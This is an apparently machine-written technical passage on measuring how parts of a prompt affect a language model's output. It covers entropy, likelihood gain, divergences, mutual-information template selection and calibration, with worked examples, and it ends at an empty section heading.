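# Measuring a Prompt's Contribution to a Language Model's Output with Entropy and Likelihood

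## Entropy, likelihood and the effect of removing part of a prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt as input and responds one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Most prompts have several parts, such as an instruction, a question, worked examples or a document to consult. A prompt part is any piece that a person could remove separately, from one word to a whole document.

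People who write prompts often want to know which parts affect the output. The direct way to find out is to remove a part and see how the output changes, which researchers call ablation. Because a language model computes a probability for every token it could produce next, ablation can show how much those probabilities change as well as whether the answer is still right. Researchers can measure the part's effect in several reasonable ways, such as a fall in entropy, a gain in the likelihood of a particular answer, or a distance between two distributions, and these measures can give very different results for the same part.

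### From token probabilities to a whole response

At each step the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(token j) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The result is the next-token distribution, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a vector that has one entry per vocabulary token and depends on the prompt and everything the model has generated so far. The program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes the next distribution. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a preset length.

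The probability of a whole response follows from the chain rule of probability. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response y, much as Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, do. Then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the response is their product, 0.1. The product of many small numbers can be too small for a computer to represent accurately, so researchers add logarithms instead. With base 2 and the sign reversed, the three tokens contribute 1, 0.32 and 2 bits, for a total of 3.32.

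Each additional token multiplies the response's probability by a number no greater than one, so long responses have low probabilities whatever their quality. Some of the measures that Xia and colleagues survey correct for this by averaging over tokens. The correction matters less when a researcher scores one fixed response under two prompts, because the length is the same both times.

The same answer can also be worded in many ways. In an example from Herbold and Lemmerich, "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" give the same answer but are different strings with different probabilities. For a yes/no or multiple-choice question, a researcher can mostly avoid this problem by reading the probabilities of the few tokens that stand for the options and rescaling them to sum to one, which gives the answer distribution. Estimating the entropy of long free-form answers is harder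 because it requires sampling many responses and grouping them by meaning.

### Surprisal, entropy and distances between distributions

The surprisal of an outcome, also called its self-information, is

s(y) = −log₂ p(y)

Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome is, in bits. An outcome with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 0.03 has a surprisal of about 5.1 bits.

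Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution P:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) explains that when a variable has low entropy, its outcome is easy to predict. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum when all outcomes are equally likely, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2.58 bits for a fair die. It depends only on the probabilities, not on which answer has which probability, so it stays the same if the right and wrong answers swap probabilities.

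A divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average extra surprisal, in bits, for someone who expected Q when the outcomes come from P. D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ. KL divergence is infinite whenever Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows. Zeros arise easily in a truncated list of probabilities or a count of sampled answers, although in theory a softmax never outputs an exact zero.

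Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how easily one could tell from a single answer which of the two distributions produced that answer. It is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1 bit.

Mutual information needs a population of prompts, where the measures so far need one or two distributions. Let C be a prompt part drawn at random from some collection, and Y the answer:

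I(C; Y) = Σ p(c, y) log₂ [p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y))] = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

This is the average number of bits by which knowing the prompt part reduces uncertainty about the answer. This average is never negative, although a particular prompt part may make the answer less certain.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes the same comparison for one prompt part c and one answer y:

pmi(c; y) = log₂ [p(y | c) / p(y)]

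PMI is positive if the prompt part c makes the answer y more likely and negative if it makes y less likely. Strictly, p(y) is the answer's probability averaged over every prompt part in the collection. A substitute that takes less computation is the probability the model gives y when run without c. PMI is then how much c raises the log-probability of y.

### Taking a part out and comparing

The procedure common to nearly all of this work is short. Run the model on the full prompt and record the answer distribution P. Take one part out, leave everything else alone, run the model again and record Q. Then compare the two runs on one of four things:

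- Entropy. The entropy change is H(Q) − H(P), the entropy without the part minus the entropy with it, so a positive number means that the part made the model more certain.
- The likelihood of a fixed response. The likelihood gain is log₂ P(y) − log₂ Q(y). The researcher has to choose y, and the choice matters: the correct answer tests whether the part helped, while the response the model actually gave tests whether the part had a hand in producing it.
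- The whole distribution, through D(P‖Q) or JS(P, Q). This picks up any movement between answers, in whatever direction.
- Accuracy, the share of test questions on which the model's answer is correct.

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average likelihood gain over all answers, with each answer weighted by its probability under the full prompt. Because it combines positive and negative gains into one number, it doesn't show which answers gained.

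Accuracy is the only one of the four measures that requires no probabilities, and it is what practitioners mostly care about. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, recommends a procedure very similar to the one above, starting with a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests. OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent runs and cut total tokens by 41–66%. These are the vendor's own figures, which it tells developers to treat as directional, but they suggest that some parts of a prompt make a negative contribution.

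Accuracy changes only when an answer's probability crosses a threshold. With two possible answers, a part of the prompt that raises the right answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a failure into a success, though the log-likelihood rises by only 0.06 bits. Raising the probability from 0.55 to 0.97 adds 0.82 bits but doesn't change accuracy. Some of this averages out over a large test set, but on a single question accuracy can be very misleading.

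A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one part of a prompt, and scoring all k parts takes k + 1 runs. These scores are known to understate the contribution of redundant parts. If two sentences in a document both state the answer, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero even though removing them together would ruin the response. Shapley values address this by averaging a part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added, but they require much more computation. Removal is also hard to define, since deleting a word can leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the model's training data.

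Herbold and Lemmerich divide the uncertainty of a response among three sources: the wording of the prompt, the random choice of tokens during generation, and the interpretation of the output by a person or another model. They argue that any analysis should state which of these it holds fixed. For ablation, this means using the same model, the same method of choosing tokens and the same grader with and without the removed part of the prompt. Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution before sampling, needs particular care because Herbold and Lemmerich consider a model at a different temperature to be effectively a different language model.

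### Two hints and two possible answers

A question with one right and one wrong answer shows how much the measures can disagree. Suppose that without a hint, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.03 and the wrong one 0.97, and that a helpful hint reverses these probabilities. In a second case, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 without a hint, and a misleading hint changes this to 0.03 for the right answer and 0.97 for the wrong one.

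| | Helpful hint | Misleading hint |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, without hint → with hint | 0.03 → 0.97 | 0.50 → 0.03 |
| Entropy, without hint → with hint | 0.19 → 0.19 bits | 1.00 → 0.19 bits |
| Entropy change | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| Likelihood gain of the right answer | +5.0 bits | −4.1 bits |
| KL divergence D(P‖Q) | 4.7 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.81 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Top answer | wrong → right | tie → wrong |

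The helpful hint moves the model from a wrong answer to the right one, with equal confidence, so the entropy change is zero because entropy measures only confidence. The misleading hint changes the entropy by 0.81 bits, so entropy alone would make it look useful and rank it above the helpful hint.

KL divergence is better at detecting that a hint had an effect, and gives 4.7 bits for the helpful one. But it is never negative, so a reader cannot tell from the misleading hint's 0.81 bits whether that hint helped or harmed. That figure equals the entropy change because the model starts from a uniform distribution, in which case D(P‖Q) always equals the fall in entropy. The two measures differ when the model starts with a preference. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the misleading case gives 1.6 bits instead of 0.81.

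Only the likelihood gain and accuracy distinguish help from harm, because both are measured against a label giving the right answer. Without a label, a researcher can still compute the likelihood gain of the model's own answer. In the misleading case, that answer is wrong and its gain is 0.96 bits. The positive gain means that the hint made the model's answer more likely, regardless of whether the answer was true.

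The helpful hint also shows why the substitute in the PMI formula needs care. Suppose that hints towards the right answer and hints towards the wrong answer are equally common and equally effective in a collection. The right answer then has an average probability of 0.5, so the PMI between the helpful hint and the right answer is log₂(0.97/0.5), or 0.96 bits. Replacing 0.5 with the right answer's probability in the run with no hint, 0.03, gives 5.0 bits. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they use different baselines.

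In an experiment on real models, Toney-Wails and Wails similarly found that entropy could change while validity did not. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts that ask for a chance outcome, such as a die roll. They ran each prompt five times as written and five times with an added phrase specifying the intended distribution, such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every response was a valid outcome with or without the phrase, so the phrase contributed nothing as measured by validity. The entropy changed, but in no consistent direction. On the die roll, the phrase raised GPT-4.1's entropy from 0.28 to 0.45 bits and lowered DeepSeek-Chat's from 1.24 to 1.16. On rock-paper-scissors, it lowered GPT-4.1's from 1.29 to 0.66 and DeepSeek-Chat's from 0.5 to 0.15.

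With five runs per version, the smaller of these shifts may be noise. It is more informative to compare the entropies with their target values, which are 2.58 bits for a fair die and 1.58 for a fair throw of rock-paper-scissors. For these prompts, a good instruction should have raised the entropy considerably. Low entropy is desirable when a question has a single right answer, but it is a fault when the task is to choose at random, and it may be one when several answers are equally good.

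### Where the probabilities come from

Whether a researcher can compute these measures depends on their access to the model. It is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers who run the model on their own hardware can get the full next-token distribution at every position. They can also feed in any response, even one the model would almost never produce by itself, and read off the probability of each token. Xia and colleagues note that some methods in their survey need only the probabilities of the tokens in the response, while computing the entropy of the next-token distribution also requires the probabilities of all the alternatives.

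Commercial providers reveal much less. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its main programming interfaces, a developer can request the log-probability of each token the model generated, plus up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. DeepSeek had the same limit of 20 when Toney-Wails and Wails ran their experiment in 2025. OpenAI's log-probabilities are natural logarithms, so −3.51 means a probability of e^(−3.51), or about 0.03. Dividing a log-probability by −0.693 (minus the natural logarithm of 2) gives the surprisal in bits.

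Twenty tokens are usually enough for a question with two answers, but entropy in general also depends on the probability of the remaining tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails grouped these into a single "other" token. This makes the estimate somewhat too low, because it ignores how probability is spread within the group. If the group holds a share ε of the probability, the missing amount is ε times the entropy of the tokens inside it. One per cent spread evenly over 100,000 tokens would lower the estimate by about 0.17 bits, nearly the whole entropy of the hinted model in the example above. Answers of several tokens, such as "27 Black" on a roulette wheel, add to the shortfall, because the interface lists alternatives only along the sequence the model actually generated.

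Likelihood gains are hard to measure through OpenAI's interface. It returns log-probabilities only for generated text, so a researcher cannot directly score a fixed response. If the right answer is a single token, it may appear among the 20 alternatives. If it drops out of the list once the hint is removed, the researcher can only put an upper limit on its probability without the hint, and so a lower limit on the gain.

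The reported probabilities also may not match the model's behaviour. DeepSeek-Chat answered "4" in all ten of its die rolls, yet the mean reported probability of the chosen token was only 0.3 for the plain prompt and 0.59 for the "fair" one. If the service had sampled independently with those probabilities, ten fours in a row would happen less than once in a thousand attempts. One possible explanation is that the interface did not report the probabilities from which the service sampled.

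Access to log-probabilities from the newest models narrowed during 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on September 3 as its most capable model, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. Under a wider rule in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop their requests for log-probabilities unless they set "reasoning effort" to "none", which turns off the model's reasoning before it answers. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, its announcement did not mention log-probabilities.

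Google's position is less clear. The company introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, and Google Cloud documents the fields for requesting them. Later posts on Google's forum describe problems with newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reproduces an error message to the same effect for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, on a request that had worked until that day. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* notes that Google's newer Interactions interface seems to omit the fields. These user reports do not establish whether Google removed the feature on purpose.

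If a provider returns only text, a researcher can estimate the probability of each answer by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers. This works tolerably for common answers and poorly for rare ones. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.03 will produce it about three times in 100 runs on average, but in about one of every 20 sets of 100 runs, it will never produce it. The estimated probability is then zero, and the estimated likelihood gain from the hint is infinite. Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite even when a count is zero, though their estimates are rough when there are few samples.

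## Choosing a prompt by mutual information, without labelled answers

People often ask a language model the same question about many inputs, such as whether each of a thousand film reviews is positive. To do this they write a template, a fixed text with a gap for the input, and its wording can greatly affect the model's accuracy. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews was 45% with one template and 90% with another. People usually choose between templates by testing them on examples with known answers, but Sorensen and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where nobody has the answers yet.

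They choose the template with the highest mutual information between the input and the model's answer. Write X for the input, Y for the answer and t for the template. Then

I(Y; X | t) = H(Y | t) − H(Y | X, t)

Here the template stays fixed and the input varies, so the score shows how much the model's answer depends on the input.

### From candidate templates to a score

Sorensen and colleagues first wrote 20 templates for each task by hand. They made these as varied as they could, framing some as exam questions, some as conversations between friends and some as Python code. They then ran each template on a few inputs, without looking at the right answers, and replaced any that led the model to put its probability on irrelevant tokens.

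The next step turns token probabilities into a distribution over the possible answers. For each answer, the procedure adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it, ignoring capital letters and spaces, and then rescales the totals to sum to 1. For example, one multiple-choice question asked what an animal in a predicament might choose besides flight, and the model gave " fight" a probability of 0.279 and " Fight" 0.065. After summing and rescaling, "Fight for life" had a probability of 0.60. Only the first token counts, so each option has to begin with a different one. The method doesn't work for summaries or translations.

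The researcher repeats this for many inputs and computes two entropies. H(Y | t) is the entropy of the average answer distribution, and is high when the template doesn't push the model towards the same answer every time. H(Y | X, t) is the average entropy of the individual answer distributions, and is low when the model is confident about each input. The researcher chooses the template with the largest difference, H(Y | t) − H(Y | X, t).

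The method doesn't need labelled answers, but it does require running the model on every combination of template and input, so scoring 20 templates on 500 inputs takes 10,000 runs. It also needs log-probabilities, which some of the newest commercial models no longer provide.

### Why low entropy is not enough

Choosing the template that makes the model most confident can select a very poor template, although the method is simpler. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a researcher tries two templates on two inputs.

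| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer distribution, first input | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Answer distribution, second input | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Average distribution | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| H(Y \| t) | 0.08 bits | 1.00 bits |
| H(Y \| X, t) | 0.08 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.53 bits |

Template A has by far the lower conditional entropy, but its mutual information is zero because the model gives the same answer whatever the input. Template B makes the model less confident, but the model's answer depends on the input.

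The answer may still be wrong, because template B's mutual information, like entropy, would stay the same if the right and wrong answers swapped probabilities. Sorensen and colleagues therefore need another reason to expect confident answers to be correct, and they appeal to calibration. A calibrated model is right about 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. They cite evidence that models are well calibrated after about one pass through their training data, and calculate that GPT-3 made 1.57 passes on average. This argument depends on how GPT-3 was trained, so it may not apply to later models.

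Their other argument is weaker. A template cannot add information about the input, so they treat its score as a lower bound on the information shared by the input and the answer, and take the highest bound as the best. But Y is the model's own answer, which changes with the template, so the scores aren't all lower bounds on the same quantity.

### Results on the models of 2022

The case for the method therefore rests mostly on experiments. Sorensen and colleagues tested it on 500 inputs from each of eight datasets, using eight models that ranged from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage, and in LAMBADA and ROCStories it supplies a missing word. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and the other four datasets have two. In these four, the model judges the sentiment of a film review (IMDB), answers a yes/no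 question about a passage (BoolQ), picks the likelier cause or effect of an event (COPA), or decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC).

With the largest model, the chosen template beat the average template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average it got 90% of the way from mean accuracy to the best available accuracy. The correlation between mutual information and accuracy across templates varied much more:

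| Dataset | GPT-3, 175B | GPT-3, 6.7B | GPT-2, 124M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| LAMBADA | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ROCStories | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| IMDB | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| COPA | 0.62 | −0.29 | 0.30 |
| WiC | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.10 |

With only 20 templates, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be chance. The score seems useful on the three open-ended datasets at every model size, but on most two-option tasks only with large models. The 90% figure applies only to the largest model. When the same model chose the template and answered the questions, the figure was 64% for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, 11% for the 6.7-billion one and 8% for each of the two 2.7-billion models. The 11% is so low mostly because of one very poor choice on COPA, where all the templates scored close to chance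 and the scale magnifies small differences.

When Sorensen and colleagues had only a handful of labelled examples, they chose better prompts by mutual information than by accuracy on those examples, because accuracy on two or four questions is mostly luck. With more examples, choosing by accuracy often worked better.

The COPA results also show that the choice can be fragile. For the largest model, the top template scored 0.044 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) and was 78.2% accurate. The second scored 0.036 nats and was 50.2% accurate, about the same as guessing, while the third scored 0.034 nats and was 76.2% accurate. If the first template had not been among the candidates, the method would have picked the second over the much more accurate third.

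These scores are tiny for a task with a maximum of 0.69 nats, even though two of the templates worked fairly well. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the higher probability, not on how much higher it is. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45 is 100% accurate, but its mutual information is only 0.007 bits if the two answers are equally common.

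Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not guarantee high accuracy. They advise using the method only with some idea of how high the score must be for the task. No single threshold suits every task, since good SQuAD templates score around 5 nats. If every candidate is poor, the method picks a poor one. As a partial safeguard, they suggest combining the answers from the five top-scoring templates. On all but one dataset, this did at least as well as combining all 20, with a quarter of the computation.

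### Rival scores and calibration

In *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023), Yang, Kim and colleagues compared mutual information with other scores that use only the model's probabilities. They prepared 100 prompts for each of 13 datasets and ran ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters, reporting mainly on OPT 2.7B because the others behaved similarly. They measured success by dividing the chosen prompt's macro F1 by the best prompt's. Macro F1 resembles accuracy but gives each answer category equal weight. This scale is more lenient than Sorensen and colleagues' scale. If the average prompt scores 60, the best 80 and the chosen one 78, the choice gets 97.5% on this scale and 90% on theirs.

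No score won on every dataset. Most of the rivals turned out to be roughly one half of the mutual information formula:

- Global entropy looks only at the model's top answer for each input and picks the prompt that spreads these answers most evenly. This approximates H(Y | t). It had the best overall result among the existing methods, at 87.8%.
- Minimum description length picks, for each input separately, the prompt with the lowest entropy. It did about as well as global entropy.
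- Local entropy picks the prompt with the highest average entropy, and did worse than the average prompt.

The second result seems to conflict with the lesson of template A, since the same rule would have chosen that template. But Yang and colleagues had excluded datasets on which every prompt did worse than chance or on which always giving the most common answer would score well. Confidence seems to be a decent guide when most prompts work, but it can still favour a prompt that makes the model give the same answer to every input.

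Combining the first two scores and using every token of each answer, instead of just the first, raised the result to 95.0%. But the combined method chooses a different prompt for each input, and its results were unstable when Yang and colleagues repeated the selection on random subsets of 50 prompts.

All these scores inherit any preference the model has for particular answers regardless of the input. Two older calibration methods divide an answer's probability by the probability it gets when the input is empty or meaningless, much like pointwise mutual information with a no-context baseline. In these tests both made results worse, whether Yang and colleagues used them to choose the prompt, to choose the answers or for both. Their own method, calibration by marginalization, divides by the answer's average probability over all the inputs:

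q(y | x, t) = p(y | x, t) / p(y | t)

Suppose a template gives two answers probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for one input and (0.7, 0.3) for another. The first answer is more probable for both inputs. The two answers' average probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the second input's probabilities by these averages gives scores of 0.875 and 1.5, so its prediction changes to the second answer. The correction needs no extra runs because the researcher has already computed all the probabilities it uses.

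Calibrating the answer probabilities improved results for more than half the prompts on each of the 13 datasets. Calibrating only the probabilities used to choose the prompt made results worse. Calibrating both, with a version of mutual information that uses all tokens, gave an F1 of 0.676, compared with 0.597 for uncalibrated global entropy. That score is over 99% of what the best prompt achieved without calibration, and about 97% of what the best prompt achieved with it.

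Mutual information and this calibration both favour evenly spread answers, which is a problem when the right answers are not evenly spread. If 95% of reviews are positive, a template that produces the right answer every time with full confidence has a mutual information of only 0.29 bits, while one that produces "negative" for half of them with full confidence scores 1 bit. Yang and colleagues report that both methods have problems under extreme imbalance.

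Some later methods add another source of evidence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) scores a set of labels by how well a model can predict each label from the others. It also tests the labels for logical consistency, because predictability alone allows degenerate solutions. *K2P* (2026) builds prompts from unlabelled inputs, using a second model as a teacher.

### Informativeness and alignment

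None of this explains why one wording suits a model better than another that looks equally clear. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* using predictors of binary sequences, for which they could try every possible prompt up to a set length.

In one experiment, the training data came equally from two kinds of coin, one landing on 1 20% of the time and the other 70%. The task was to find a prompt that made the predictor behave as if it faced the 70% coin. Ten 1s in a row work better than a typical sample from that coin, even though the coin would rarely produce them. After ten 1s, an ideal predictor assigns the 20% coin a probability of only 0.0004%, compared with 0.3% after seven 1s and three 0s. If the training data had instead come equally from coins of every bias, ten 1s would suggest a coin that nearly always lands on 1. The best long prompts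 in that case contain about 70% 1s.

Wenliang and colleagues express this dependence on training through a quantity they call predictor-aligned mutual information. Let S be the prompt, Y the output, p(y | s) the distribution of outputs a person intends when using prompt s, and m(y | s) the model's actual distribution. Then

PAMI(S; Y) = I(S; Y) − E[D(p(y | s) ‖ m(y | s))]

where E is the average over prompts. The first term, informativeness, is high when different prompts stand for clearly different tasks. The second is a penalty for misalignment between the intended effect of a prompt and its effect on this model. Suppose someone invents two code words, one meaning "answer yes" and the other "answer no", and uses them equally often. The informativeness is 1 bit. A model that has never seen the code words and answers yes or no with equal probability incurs a penalty of 1 bit, so the total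 is zero.

Wenliang and colleagues define mutual information between the prompt and the output across several tasks, whereas Sorensen and colleagues measure it between the input and the answer under one template. The Wenliang formula simplifies to H(Y) + E[log₂ m(y | s)]. H(Y) doesn't depend on the prompts, so maximising the formula means finding the prompts that give the intended outputs the highest average log-likelihood. Wenliang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is heuristic and rearranges the log-likelihood. The definition requires examples of the right output, so it can't replace a method that works without them.

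Wenliang and colleagues also tried natural language, fine-tuning GPT-2 and Gemma-3 on film reviews and searching for the prompt that best predicted reviews of a given sentiment. The best prompt did not always express that sentiment. The search rarely found the best prompt with 250 reviews, and it needed about 1,700 to find it half the time. The researchers call their binary tasks drastic simplifications of natural language, and they do not fully study the effects of training after pretraining.

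### Whole templates and their parts

Sorensen and colleagues' score ranks complete templates. It gives no credit to the instruction, the worked examples or the punctuation separately, and they did not use it for ablation. Still, some of their templates differ by a single part. Four BoolQ templates share the same instruction and differ in the number of worked examples:

| Worked examples | Mutual information (nats) | Accuracy |
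|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 | 68.2% |
| 1 | 0.077 | 77.8% |
| 2 | 0.037 | 74.0% |
| 3 | 0.055 | 75.0% |

Here the score rises and falls with accuracy, and adding the second example lowers both. The correct answer to each of the first two examples is yes, so the second may have pushed the model towards yes.

For two IMDB templates, however, the one with higher mutual information is less accurate. They differ only in word order, with "positive or negative" in the first and "negative or positive" in the second. The first has mutual information of 0.042 nats and accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 0.026 nats and 85.2% for the second. Choosing the word order by mutual information would therefore have lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

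## Whether a more informative prompt lowers the entropy of the answer

Mutual information ranks templates by their effect over many inputs. A person who adds a sentence to a single prompt usually wants to know only whether that sentence made the model more certain. Relevant information might seem always to have this effect. In *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) stated this expectation as a theorem, which they have since revised, and tested it by removing material from exam questions.

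### Prompts as descriptions of a hidden concept

Zhang and colleagues start from a theory that language models learn, during training, to infer a hidden, or "latent", concept behind a text. They define a concept as an abstraction from examples that have something in common, and describe it by its attributes. In one of their examples, a short biography of Alan Turing, the attributes include being an English mathematician and having introduced the Turing machine. A prompt that mentions only an English mathematician fits thousands of people, while a prompt with all the attributes fits only Turing.

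In their prompt-response concept model, a language model produces a response y from a prompt x in three steps:

y = g_y(g_c(g_x(x)))

The function g_x maps the prompt to a prompt concept, g_c maps the prompt concept to a response concept, and g_y maps the response concept to the response. On a medical exam question, the prompt concept might be the patient's condition, the response concept might be the right treatment, and the response might be the letter of an option.

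Write X for the prompt, Z_x and Z_y for the two concepts, and Y for the response. The central result is an upper limit on the entropy of the response:

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Z_x | X) + H(Z_y | Z_x) + H(Y | Z_y)

H(Z_x | X) measures uncertainty about what the prompt describes. H(Z_y | Z_x) is high when the model maps the same prompt concept to different content on different runs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to the quality of the model. H(Y | Z_y) comes from the many ways to word the same content and from any randomness in the task itself, such as a coin toss. Only H(Z_x | X) depends on how informative the prompt is, so it is the term a better prompt can reduce.

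### The proof

The argument has four steps:

1. Two different concepts cannot have the same full set of attributes. A prompt that states every attribute therefore fits only one concept, and H(Z_x | X) is zero.
2. Each new attribute that the prompt does not already imply carries some information about the concept, so it lowers H(Z_x | X).
3. The prompt affects the response only through the prompt concept. The chain rule of entropy then gives the upper limit above, which falls as H(Z_x | X) falls.
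4. A quantity can stay level or rise while its upper limit falls. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a standard result, that conditioning on extra text X′ cannot raise entropy: H(Y | X, X′) ≤ H(Y | X).

The proof assumes that the model has learned all three functions perfectly, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. For instance, the order of worked examples in a prompt can affect a real model's answers, and their theory doesn't account for that.

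They also claim that the entropy strictly falls, but their proof wrongly treats H(Y | X) as the average of H(Y | Z_x) over the concepts that the prompt allows. Suppose a prompt fits two concepts equally well, and each leads to a definite but different answer. The average entropy is then zero, but the response has an entropy of 1 bit. The correct formula adds the mutual information between the response and the concept given the prompt. The weaker claim, that entropy does not rise on average, still holds because it depends only on the inequality in step 4.

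### A true and relevant sentence that raises entropy

That inequality holds on average over all the extra text that could have been added. Suppose a prompt describes a patient with a fever and a cough who must have influenza, COVID-19 or a cold. The next sentence of the prompt gives the result of an influenza test that is never wrong.

| | No test result | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
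| Probability of this result | | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Influenza | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| COVID-19 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.57 bits | 0 | 1.00 bits |
| KL divergence from the answer without a result | | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |

The average entropy with a test result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.10 bits, so the test lowers entropy by 0.47 bits on average. But a negative result raises it from 0.57 to 1.00 bits. If the patient has COVID-19, the negative result is true and relevant, and it makes the right answer ten times as likely, a likelihood gain of 3.3 bits. The entropy reduction is still −0.43 bits, because the result rules out a wrong answer that had high probability without determining which answer is right.

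The KL divergence also averages 0.47 bits over the two results, because both averages equal the mutual information between the test result and the answer. But the two measures differ for a single result, as the negative test shows.

This example satisfies all the assumptions of the prompt-response concept model. Each illness is a concept, the test result is an attribute, and the probabilities follow exactly from Bayes' rule. The theorem allows the rise in entropy because H(Y | X, X′) averages over positive and negative results. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, however, a prompt varies only in its wording while its meaning stays fixed, so "The test was negative" is one particular outcome, and conditioning on one outcome can raise or lower entropy.

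In a real language model, even the average entropy can rise. The inequality requires the answer distribution without a test result to equal the average of the distributions with each result, weighted by how likely each result is. A language model may not meet this condition, because it computes each distribution from a different prompt. For example, a model might give influenza a probability of 0.99 with no test result, 0.6 after a positive result and 0.4 after a negative one. The entropy of its answer would then rise after either result.

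### Removing material from exam questions

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, and removed a growing share of each question's context. They removed random sentences in one version, replaced random tokens with spaces in another, and in a third deleted specific facts that a language model had picked out. The removals were cumulative. They sampled 100 answers to each question at temperature 1, computed the entropy over the answer options, and averaged it over the questions.

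As they removed more of the context, accuracy fell for every model and entropy rose, though not at every step for the smaller models. They found the same pattern on ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, three other sets of questions. The effect of context was large enough to offset differences between models. Gemma2 27B with the full context was more accurate than GPT-4o mini with 80% of it or less.

These results are good evidence that a more informative prompt lowers entropy on average, at least when the added context is true and relevant. They don't show that every sentence lowers it, because an average over 100 questions would hide a few that raise it. Zhang and colleagues removed single sentences from ten RACE questions and found that the same sentence sometimes mattered for several models, but ten questions are too few to estimate how often a useful sentence raises entropy.

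Another of their experiments shows how loosely entropy and accuracy can be related. They looked for RACE questions that six models all understood in the same way, judged by whether each model's descriptions of the question had the same meaning. They found five and sampled 500 answers to each from every model.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemma2 27B | 100% | 0 |
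| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.8% | 0.02 bits |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.2% | 0.54 bits |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 60.0% | 0.18 bits |

Qwen2 had a third of Llama 3's entropy but was less accurate. On one question it chose the same wrong option all 500 times, so its entropy was zero. Any added sentence that occasionally led it to the right answer would have raised its entropy.

### Measuring the entropy of a free-form answer

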